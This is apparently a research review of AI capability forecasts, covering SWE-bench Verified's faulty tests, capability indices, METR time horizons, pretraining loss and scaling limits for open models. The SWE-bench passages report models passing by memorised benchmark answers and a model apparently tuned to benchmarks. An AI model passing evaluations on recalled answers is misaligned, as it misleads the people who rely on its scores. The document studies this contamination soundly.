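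Better training therefore seems to explain more of the underestimates than longer thinking does, except on RE-Bench, where the reported scores depend on many attempts. A forecaster could account for longer thinking by adding the computation budget as an input, but would have to predict the improvement from training itself, because it would already be present at a modest budget.

The strong forecast for SWE-bench Verified may have avoided being too low, as most of the others were, because the best public scores already included much of the benefit of extra computation and careful agent design, so extrapolating from them included some of that benefit too. Cybench had received less of this attention, which left more room for a sudden gain. This is a guess, and there is another possible reason why scores on SWE-bench Verified stalled near 80%.

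### When the benchmark itself wears out

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers remove faulty problems from an older benchmark. It stopped using SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Faulty tests reject correct solutions, which makes scores too low, and models have seen some of the problems and solutions during training, which makes scores too high.

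To look for faulty tests, OpenAI took 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation detail. For example, one set of tests imports a function by a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 26 others, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

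Mythos Preview left only about 30 problems unsolved in the whole benchmark, so it must have solved more than 50 of the 82. If all 82 had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%, and the forecast of 87% could not have come true. There are two possible explanations for the solved problems: either a better model can often guess what a faulty test requires, or the models have memorized the answers.

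OpenAI found clear signs that models had memorized parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned the software's release notes, which named a parameter that the tests required. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the benchmark. All three could reproduce original fixes or exact wording for some problems, and Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification number to do so.

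These faults may explain why GPT-5.2 scored 80.0% rather than the 87% forecast in January. Its score corresponds to 400 solved problems. If the 31 almost impossible problems it solved were all among the 82 faulty ones, removing the faulty problems leaves 369 solved out of 418, or 88%. On this rough count the forecast was almost exactly right, and the apparent slowdown came from the tests. However, memory may also have helped GPT-5.2 on some of the 418, in which case 88% is too high.

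Epoch AI is less convinced that faulty tests explain the stall. It had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems were faulty, and at least one model had solved 87% of all the problems in Epoch AI's own runs. Both figures are consistent with scores well above 81%. Even so, Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page about it.

Exposure raises the opposite doubt about the 90% date, because the forecast would be right for the wrong reason if Mythos Preview had memorised more answers. To check for this, Anthropic had a Claude model estimate the probability that each solution came from memory. *SWE-bench*, another page in the online summary, explains that this check looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and that a second check used fixed rules. Mythos Preview kept its lead over earlier models however strictly Anthropic filtered out suspicious solutions,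 according to *Section 6* of the summary. This is useful evidence, but a model that has memorised only the name of a parameter, as GPT-5.2 had, could write otherwise original code and pass the filter.

Results on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark that OpenAI now recommends, are more persuasive. OpenAI found much less evidence that models had been exposed to its problems, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. Mythos Preview scored 77.8%, compared with 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. This 24-point gain makes it unlikely that memorization explains most of the jump on the older benchmark.

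The published forecasts were for scores on SWE-bench Verified with its faults included, so the error of −6 points and the correct interval both still count. But they are poor evidence about coding ability, because the January error could mean either that progress was slower than expected or that roughly one problem in six had a faulty test. For now, Cybench is the more informative test of the method, because the score of 82% was well below the benchmark's ceiling and the forecast was still 16 points too low.

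## How far did reasoning models depart from earlier trends in overall capability?

Faulty tests, memorised answers and changing agent programs distort results on individual benchmarks. A capability score that combines dozens of benchmarks is less affected by the faults of any one, so it better shows whether progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. On the index that Ho and colleagues built at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, the best models gained about 0.35 units a year until spring 2024 and about 0.69 a year afterwards. It is less clear when the change began and how much of it reasoning models caused.

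### How the index gets its scale

Ho and colleagues fitted their logistic formula by estimating all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, a total of 253 free parameters, from 1,324 scores. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then used a standard least-squares program to adjust these values until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to link one benchmark to another.

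The scores alone don't determine the scale, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

Capability rose steadily, although the fit does not use release dates or training compute and so does not require a steady rise. From 2023 onwards, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times, each time dropping some benchmarks at random, the median rate was 0.54.

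Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses different units. GPT-5 has an ECI score of 150 by definition (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026, *Frontier Lag*), and Epoch AI places Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 when it matches other indices to the ECI. The two models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one unit on that scale corresponds to very roughly 24 ECI points.

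### The extrapolation from September 2024

To test the index as a forecasting tool, Ho and colleagues extended the frontier trend from the start of September 2024 and compared it with the following year. The line was slightly too low. Every model that advanced the frontier after the cutoff was a reasoning model, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. (The caption of their chart puts the cutoff at the start of September, but the text at one point says October. An October cutoff would have let the first reasoning models into the fit and made the test easier.)

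The researchers show the shortfall only on a chart, but their published capability scores allow a rough reconstruction. The highest-scoring model in early September 2024 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.81. The table below starts from that score in June 2024 and adds 0.352 units a year, the slope the researchers later estimated for the period before spring 2024.

| Model | Release | Reasoning model? | Old slope | Estimated capability | Signed error |
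|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | Yes | 1.89 | 2.16 | +0.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | No | 1.93 | 1.97 | +0.04 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 1.98 | 2.28 | +0.30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Yes | 2.05 | 2.22 | +0.17 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 2.05 | 2.09 | +0.04 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 2.10 | 2.51 | +0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Yes | 2.13 | 2.26 | +0.13 |
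| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 2.21 | 2.65 | +0.44 |

The two models without a reasoning mode matched the earlier trend almost exactly, while all six reasoning models were above it. The prediction error for o1-mini, the smaller model that OpenAI released alongside o1-preview, was already more than half as large as GPT-5's. Capability seems to have jumped suddenly and then grown faster than before.

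These errors are larger than the "slight" one that Ho and colleagues describe. The likely reason is that a forecaster in September 2024 would have fitted the line to all the data available by then, including several strong models from that spring and summer, and found a slope steeper than 0.352. The reasoning models' capabilities were also measured at high reasoning settings, so the table includes gains from extra computation at answer time as well as from training.

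The test was also not fully blind. Ho and colleagues describe extending the earlier part of their finished series of capability scores, and they do not mention recalculating those scores from the data available in September 2024. Of the benchmarks they list, 17 appeared after 1 September 2024, including FrontierMath, Terminal Bench and WeirdML, so nearly half of the tests behind the index did not exist at the time of the imagined forecast.

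The later benchmarks are mostly hard ones, which separate strong models. Without them, a forecaster would have had to rank the best models of mid-2024 largely by tests on which they already scored near the maximum, where a difference of a point or two may be noise. The estimated slope would have been less certain and could have been higher or lower. A strict repeat might therefore change the size of the miss, but it probably would not eliminate the miss, because o1 and o3 were far ahead of GPT-4o on the benchmarks that already existed.

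### A break that came too early

Ho and colleagues also looked for a change of pace without assuming when it happened. They fitted two straight lines to the frontier, choosing the breakpoint that best fit the data. The break fell in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This increase, by a factor of 1.95, was just below the factor of two they had set as the threshold for detecting an acceleration. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the factor to about 1.7 and moves the break to mid-2024.

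April 2024 is five months before o1-preview, but the method isn't precise enough to rule out that reasoning models started the acceleration. When Ho and colleagues tested it on simulated histories in which progress never changed pace, it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of them on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If an acceleration were as likely as not beforehand, and the method caught 90% of real ones, a detection would raise the probability only to about 70%, and the real data fell just short of a detection.

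The estimated date is also likely to be too early because of how the lines are fitted. If the two lines have to meet, as they do in the simulated histories, the fit cannot represent a sudden jump. The steeper line gains 0.337 units a year on the older one, so it needs almost ten months to reach the 0.27-unit gap that appeared when o1-mini was released. The fit can therefore approximate the jump only by bending before it happens.

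Epoch AI's comparison of curves supports this reading. On three of its four measures, the best fit was a pair of separate lines, which allows for a jump between them. This fit shows both a one-off jump for reasoning models and a trend two to three times as steep. Epoch AI adds that the division isn't clean, because developers expanded reinforcement learning, answer-time computation and written-out reasoning within the same few months. The three measures also draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

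Still, some of the speed-up may have begun before reasoning models. On the original index, the record rose by 0.07 units in the year from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, then by 0.14 in the three and a half months to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model. With so few releases, such a pattern can arise by chance. Reasoning models remain the best explanation for most of the departure, mainly because GPT-4.5 and the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models either, stayed so close to the old slope. The April date is little evidence for or against this explanation.

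### What the missed slope does to a forecast

Someone who used the old slope for one year when the new one applied would have predicted 0.337 units too little capability. On a benchmark, that error has these effects:

| Prediction on the old slope | Actual score, benchmark slope 1 | Actual score, benchmark slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 66% |
| 90% | 93% | 95% |

An error of 8 points near the middle of the curve is about as large as the typical error of the best method that Pimpale and colleagues backtested. So after one year, on a benchmark with a gentle slope, the largest known break in the capability trend would have been hard to distinguish from ordinary forecasting error. After two years of using the wrong capability trend, a prediction of 50% would be 16 points too low on a benchmark with slope 1 and 29 points too low on one with slope 2.

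The same gap looks much bigger on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues related the two measures with the formula

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is capability and the result is in minutes. The correlation was strong, with an R² of 0.85. Adding 0.337 to C multiplies the time horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.337), or about 3.5. A forecaster who expected models to manage two-hour tasks would have found them managing seven-hour ones. The benchmark score moves by a few points because it has a ceiling, while the time horizon has none and grows exponentially.

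### Time horizons: four months, not seven

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. Its researchers timed skilled people on software tasks, then had models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fitted an S-curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

Across models from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR noted that it seemed to double about every four months among models from 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that this faster estimate rested on only six models. Both rates can be treated as forecasts, since they were published before most of today's reasoning models existed. The horizon would grow 3.3-fold in a year at the seven-month rate and eightfold at the four-month rate.

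The record since then favours the faster rate. METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, was just under an hour. Starting from 55 minutes, the two rates give these predictions for later models:

| Model | Release | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 65 min | 74 min | 92 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 94 min | 140 min | 137 min |
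| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 134 min | 260 min | 290 min |

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers behind the measure, discusses the time horizon estimate of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. After nine months, the slower forecast was too low by a factor of more than two, and the faster one was too low by about 10%. This tested the forecasts on later releases, but a forecast could easily have passed by luck, since a forecaster in March 2025 had to choose between the long trend, which had far more data behind it, and the short one.

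METR has since revised the measure. In January 2026 it published version 1.1, with more of the long tasks that stronger models need. According to *METR Time Horizons*, models from 2024 and 2025 double their horizons about every three and a half months on this version, or roughly tenfold a year. The estimates then moved again within weeks. A post in the *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal newsletter, lists METR's figures from before and after an update on 20 February:

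| Models included | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 195.8 days (6.4 months) | 182.7 days (6.0 months) |
| From 2023 onwards | 165.3 days (5.4 months) | 122.6 days (4.0 months) |

The interval around the last figure runs from 99.6 to 149.1 days, well below seven months. But the estimate for models since 2023 fell by 43 days in one update, because of both new models and changes in method. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions correcting a modelling error in the same period. Anyone who scores an old forecast against the time horizon needs to say which version they used.

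### How much the horizons can bear

The doubling time is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time.

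An error that varies with task length does not cancel out. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would distort the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a related problem in the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes barely get harder for AI as they get longer. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

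The formula of Ho and colleagues gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 15, and o1 about 46. The frontier was crossing the easy stretch just when horizons began to double faster in 2024, so part of that speed-up may come from the tasks rather than the models. This does not explain 2025, because every model in the table of forecasts above already had a horizon of more than 30 minutes, and horizons kept doubling about every four months.

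By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the most capable models. Most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less, and METR described even the expanded set as nearly saturated. If a model completes almost every task, its time horizon is somewhere beyond the longest tasks, and the exact estimate depends on the few it fails.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities still follow an exponential path, but models are weaker where success depends on judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none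 of the designs useful. The four-month doubling time therefore describes tasks with a checkable result, and forecasters cannot assume that it holds for other kinds of work.

### Pretraining loss in 2026

In November 2026 a different measure showed a much sharper break than any in 2024. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 onward. Finnveden had used the same measure as a capability score in 2020. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each actual next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). OpenAI calculated it on text from its own code that it had kept out of training.

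Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to these figures, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability OpenAI's best base model assigned to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and at a rate of about 17% a year afterwards.

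Loss has changed slowly, which helps to explain why reasoning models broke the older capability trends. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separate them. Over much the same period, capability on the index of Ho and colleagues rose by more than a full unit. Lorica (2026) gives the clearest example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, where GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A forecaster who knew only o3's exact loss would have predicted a score near 127, about 22 points too low.

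Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining, and published Anthropic's curve alongside OpenAI's.

The steep fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 has not so far produced a jump in benchmark results. In a short research note published on 5 December, and described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR observes that the loss breaks its trend while the ECI and METR's own capability index, the MCI, do not. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, so a better base model need not gain a matching amount on benchmarks. It presents this as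 a hypothesis, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

The factor of seven may also overstate the change. Its denominator is very small, so if loss had really fallen by 0.044 a year before 2026 instead of 0.022, the factor would be 3.5. Mowshowitz relays a concern that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the early progress and inflate the factor. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small.

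The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation, that OpenAI was catching up. On this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then put the accumulated research into one new base model, released around March 2026, close to the bend in the curve. Averaged over the period since GPT-3.5, loss would have fallen by roughly 0.04 or 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate and well below the recent one. If gw is right, extrapolating from the 2026 trend would be as misleading as extrapolating from the earlier flat one was. There isn't yet enough data to tell, because the steep part of the curve covers less than a year.

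### One company's speed-up or the whole frontier's?

Benchmark results do show a further acceleration at one company. In October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, using the company's own variant of the ECI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's broader estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

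The chart of Anthropic's scores that METR could publish has the same ambiguity as the break of 2024. dprkay (2026) redrew it in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the points also fit a jump when Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. The choice affects the next forecast because a jump raises the level once, while a steeper slope widens the gap every month.

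The field as a whole may not have accelerated a second time. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a forum thread, includes a November 2026 post that separates the ECI by company and attributes the 2024 break in the trend to OpenAI. Anthropic's models kept their earlier pace until late 2025, then sped up by a similar factor. Each company has doubled its pace once, and the frontier followed OpenAI's trend while OpenAI was ahead.

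The capability scores of Ho and colleagues fit this account, although they end before Anthropic's own speed-up. These are average rates between two models from the same company:

| Company | Before mid-2024 | From mid-2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.15 units a year (GPT-4 to GPT-4o) | 0.71 units a year (GPT-4o to GPT-5) |
| Anthropic | 0.43 units a year (Claude 2.0 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.49 units a year (Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4) |

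Rates based on two models are crude, and OpenAI's first rate is low partly because GPT-4 was so advanced for its time. But Anthropic's rate hardly changed, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 both have reasoning modes. A reasoning mode alone was evidently not enough to cause a large departure from the trend. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, while the more common explanation for the 2025 speed-up is that AI agents had begun to help with the research.

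Forecasters would have made a much larger error by extending Anthropic's earlier trend than by extending the frontier's, because the ECI as a whole has not broken its trend. In dprkay's account of METR's chart, Anthropic's recent trend is 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the break. Extending the earlier trend from October 2025 would have given a result about 14 points too low after a year, roughly two-thirds of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic has now caught up and taken OpenAI's place at the frontier. If it stays there at its current pace, the frontier's trend will steepen too.

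## Do score limits fitted to older open models hold for newer ones?

Capability indices follow the best few models of each period, most of which are closed. Thousands of developers adapt open models, and they want to know the best score they can realistically expect from a given amount of pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, by Hanlin Zhang, Jikai Jin, Vasilis Syrgkanis and Sham Kakade (February 2026), estimates this by predicting, for each amount of pretraining compute, a score that 98% of models should stay below. Limits fitted to older models held for newer ones on four of six benchmarks. Newer models exceeded the limits in mathematics and, for a while, in following instructions. The four successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because models could not write out their reasoning on those tests.

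### A limit for all but the top 2%

Two developers can start from the same base model and get very different scores because their post-training (all training after pretraining) differs. Pretraining compute does not capture this difference. Ruan and colleagues predicted typical scores, while Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimate the upper end of the range, which they call the capability boundary.

At each level of compute, a limit that leaves 2% of models above it is less sensitive to a single odd result than the highest score would be. For example, one model based on Llama-3.2-1B scored 48% on the hardest problems in MATH, while the next best model with the same base scored 8%. The first model's name includes "Benchmaxx", which suggests that its developer optimized it for the benchmarks. The highest score also tends to rise simply because more people submit models.

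The boundary is an S-curve:

limit = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + b·z)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest value of the curve, and L is how far the curve rises above it. The slope b cannot be negative, so the limit never falls as compute increases. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the fitted limit is 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest MATH problems.

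An ordinary regression would put this curve through the middle of the scores. Quantile regression moves it to the top by penalising errors unequally:

- a model above the limit costs 0.98 for each point of distance;
- a model below the limit costs 0.02 for each point of distance.

Suppose 2 out of 100 models are above the limit. Raising the limit by one point reduces the penalty for those two by 2 × 0.98 = 1.96 and increases it for the other 98 by 98 × 0.02 = 1.96. The total penalty does not change, so the limit is already in the right place. If three models were above the limit, raising it would reduce the total penalty.

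Coverage error is the share of models at or below the limit minus the intended 98%. If 96% of models are at or below the limit, the coverage error is −2 points, and 4% of models exceed the limit, twice the intended 2%. A negative error means that the old limit is too low for the newer models.

### Four periods, each tested on the next

The scores come from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Pimpale and colleagues also used for their backtest. The company Hugging Face ran it, using these six benchmarks:

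| Benchmark | What it tests | How the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | A mixture of difficult reasoning tasks | Multiple choice |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Multiple choice, 4 options |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge, with harder questions than MMLU | Multiple choice, 10 options |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories, such as murder mysteries | Multiple choice, 2 to 5 options |
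| IFEval | Following explicit instructions, such as a minimum length | Written text |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in MATH | Written text |

The released data cover 4,576 models, but only 3,663 have the parameter and token counts needed to calculate compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues divided the models into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. They fitted the limit to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next, so each test covered only about three months ahead. They also left out any newer model whose compute was outside the range of the older models, so they never tested the limit on larger training runs.

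Many of the newer models were also built on older base models. In the last period, 197 models were based on Llama-3-8B, which Meta had released the previous April, and 133 on Qwen2-7B. Only 48 were based on Phi-4, which Microsoft released in December 2024. The tests therefore mostly measure how much post-training had improved on familiar base models.

### Four limits held and two broke

*Executive summary*, an overview of an independent reanalysis of the released scores, confirms the main result. The reanalysis rebuilt the method from its equations and also reran the original code, and both gave the same coverage errors on newer models. This table gives the errors in percentage points:

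| Benchmark | Periods used for fitting (average) | July–Sept. 2024 | Oct.–Dec. 2024 | Jan.–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | +1.7 | +1.4 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| GPQA | +1.9 | +2.0 | +1.8 | +1.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | +1.6 | +0.5 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| MuSR | +1.8 | +1.6 | +1.8 | +1.3 |
| IFEval | +1.5 | −6.7 | −0.8 | +1.9 |
| MATH Level 5 | +0.6 | −5.0 | −1.2 | −3.1 |

On MATH, too many newer models exceeded the limit in all three tests. The largest breach was in the first test, where about 7% exceeded it, compared with the intended 2%. This happened in the summer of 2024, so limits based on pretraining compute were already failing in mathematics before anyone had released a widely used open reasoning model.

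IFEval had an even larger breach that summer, but by early 2025 almost no model exceeded its limit, so the claim that the IFEval limit drifts rests mainly on one of the three tests. Across the three tests combined, 2.6% of newer models exceeded the IFEval limit and 4.8% exceeded the MATH limit.

The reanalysis also shuffled the models' dates at random, which reduced the difference in average coverage error between the two drifting benchmarks and the four stable ones from 3.9 points to 0.9. Most of the difference therefore depends on when the models appeared. This is better evidence than a standard significance test, which would treat hundreds of variants of one base model as independent. Some of the drift could still come from a change in which model families people submitted.

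On the other four benchmarks, Zhang, Jin and colleagues report coverage errors below 2 points. The size of these errors matters less than their sign, because coverage cannot exceed 100% and so a positive error can never be larger than 2 points. All 12 errors were positive, which means that in each test fewer than 2% of newer models exceeded the limits. On GPQA in the summer of 2024, none did.

These limits were set above nearly all the scores used to fit them, so newer models had to improve by more than a trivial amount to exceed one. On GPQA, an average of only 0.07% of models exceeded the limit in the periods used to fit it. One probable cause is that the fit uses a smoothed version of the unequal penalty, in which models slightly below the limit still raise it. If every model had the same score, the smoothed penalty would be lowest with the limit 7.8 points (ln(49)/50) above that score.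 GPQA scores are fairly close together, so the effect there could be substantial. In the reanalysis, a sharper penalty moved the published limits by up to 3.3 points.

The S-curve's average calibration error, the mean size of its coverage errors regardless of sign, was 2.2 points on later periods. The error was 2.5 points for a more flexible curve and 3.6 for a flat limit that didn't depend on compute. Including compute helps because a flat limit is too generous for small models and too strict for large ones. But a limit of 100% for every model would have an error of exactly 2 points, slightly better than the S-curve, and would be useless to a developer, so calibration has to be judged together with the unequal penalty, which also counts how far models fall below the limit. On that measure, the S-curve and the more flexible curve were practically tied.

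### How far the mathematics limit moved

Coverage error counts the models above a limit but does not show how far above it they are. For that, Zhang, Jin and colleagues fitted a second formula, based on the number of parameters and the release date, to the leaderboard models and a later collection. These are its estimated limits for a model with 13 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Earliest date | Latest date | Change in points | Change on the logit scale |
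|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 3% | 94% | 91 | 6.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% | 37 | 1.8 |

Even on the logit scale, the change in mathematics was more than three times the change on MMLU-Pro. Part of this difference comes from guessing, since a model that picks at random gets about 10% on MMLU-Pro. After subtracting the effect of guessing, the change on MMLU-Pro is 2.7 and the ratio falls to 2.3. The remaining difference is most likely because post-training can improve mathematics scores without adding much knowledge.

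A small model from the latest period could therefore approach the top score in mathematics but not in broad knowledge. If the logarithm in the same formula is natural, doubling the size of a 13-billion-parameter model would raise its score limit in that period by about 8 points on MMLU-Pro and 2 on MATH. The extra parameters still help in mathematics, but the score has little room left to rise.

The 91-point rise overstates how inaccurate a formula based on compute would have been. The rise is measured at a fixed number of parameters, but developers greatly increased the amount of text they trained models of a given size on. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-14B on 18 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama-2-13B, so the newer model used about ten times as much compute. Such a formula would therefore have predicted some improvement.

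A fairer comparison starts from the limit of 54% at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is roughly the compute needed to train a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens. The latest estimated limit for a model of that size is 94%, or 40 points higher. This gap is also only a rough measure of the error, because the two limits come from different formulas and many recent small models are trained on more than 13 trillion tokens. Even so, a developer who relied on the 54% limit could have seriously underestimated how well a small model would do in mathematics a year later.

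### Were the mathematics scores comparable?

Some of the apparent movement in the limits could come from how answers were marked. The leaderboard originally required models to finish each MATH answer with a fixed sentence, and it marked many correct answers wrong if they used another format. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the company replaced the marking software and rescored all 3,751 models submitted by then, which raised the average score by 4.66 points. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because those models usually put their answers in a box that the old software could not read.

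Rescoring every model with the same software should remove most of this problem. The old scores would distort a trend over time because Qwen models made up a growing share of the leaderboard. They could also distort a comparison with models tested later using different software. If the limit came from the old scoring and the newer models' results from the new scoring, models could exceed the limit without being better at mathematics. If the limit came from the new scoring and the newer models' results from the old, real progress could go unnoticed.

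Models might also have seen the test problems during training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues checked for this by comparing scores on the 2025 AIME, whose problems became public on 6 February 2025, with scores on MATH-500, an older problem set. Later models that had learned the AIME answers should do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. Among 90 models with overlapping MATH-500 scores, those released after the contest did somewhat better on AIME, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

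That result does not rule out a fairly large effect. As a check, the reanalysis added an artificial advantage of 0.8 on the logit scale to the later models, and the test estimated an advantage of 1.38. Because the method is a linear regression, the original estimate must have been about 0.58, enough to raise a score of 50% to 64%. The test also does not measure exposure to MATH-500 itself, which was public before any of these models appeared.

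### Models released up to March 2026

The leaderboard closed on 13 March 2025, about two months after DeepSeek-R1 appeared. To extend the test, Zhang, Jin and colleagues ran the same six benchmarks on about 2,400 more open models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. They call this collection Proteus-2k. It includes popular models that users had never submitted to the leaderboard and recent ones such as Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They also hand-picked official releases from late 2025, including OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI and two Nemotron families from Nvidia.

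The limits fitted to the leaderboard stayed above the best newer scores on most benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Three-month tests | Newly evaluated models |
|---|---|---|
| BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Limits held | Limits held |
| IFEval | Broken in summer 2024, held in early 2025 | Limit held |
| MATH Level 5 | Broken in all three tests | Several models clearly above the limit |

The exceptions on MATH were models released after the leaderboard closed. The limit rose mainly for models with a lot of pretraining compute, and there was little sign of a general rise for those with less. Applying the same correction to all models would therefore raise the limit too much for models with less compute. The three-month tests show a similar pattern, with the largest errors at medium and high compute.

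For the five other benchmarks, these results suggest that the limits can hold for up to a year, much longer than the first tests could show. But many of the models in the collection appeared while the leaderboard was still open, so they test whether the limits apply to a wider range of models rather than to later ones. The Hugging Face page for the data shows about 2,450 rows, while the breakdown by base model covers 1,346 models. Only 171 of these come from three clearly newer bases (Qwen3-4B, Gemma 3 1B and SmolLM3-3B). Even if all 124 models listed under "others" also had new bases, the share would be 22%.

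The evidence for these newest models also consists of charts rather than coverage errors. Even if every new score falls below the limit, the limit may be far too high. It is hard to tell whether it is accurate without the coverage errors and the distances between the scores and the limit.

Whether the limits hold also depends on the benchmark. Zhang, Jin and colleagues repeated the analysis on the leaderboard's first version, which used older tests. The limits on GSM8K and TruthfulQA rose a great deal between the first two periods, and the limits on all six benchmarks had stopped rising by the third. By then, only MMLU still showed a clear benefit from more compute. On separate public data that included closed models, the GPQA limit rose clearly with compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME did not.

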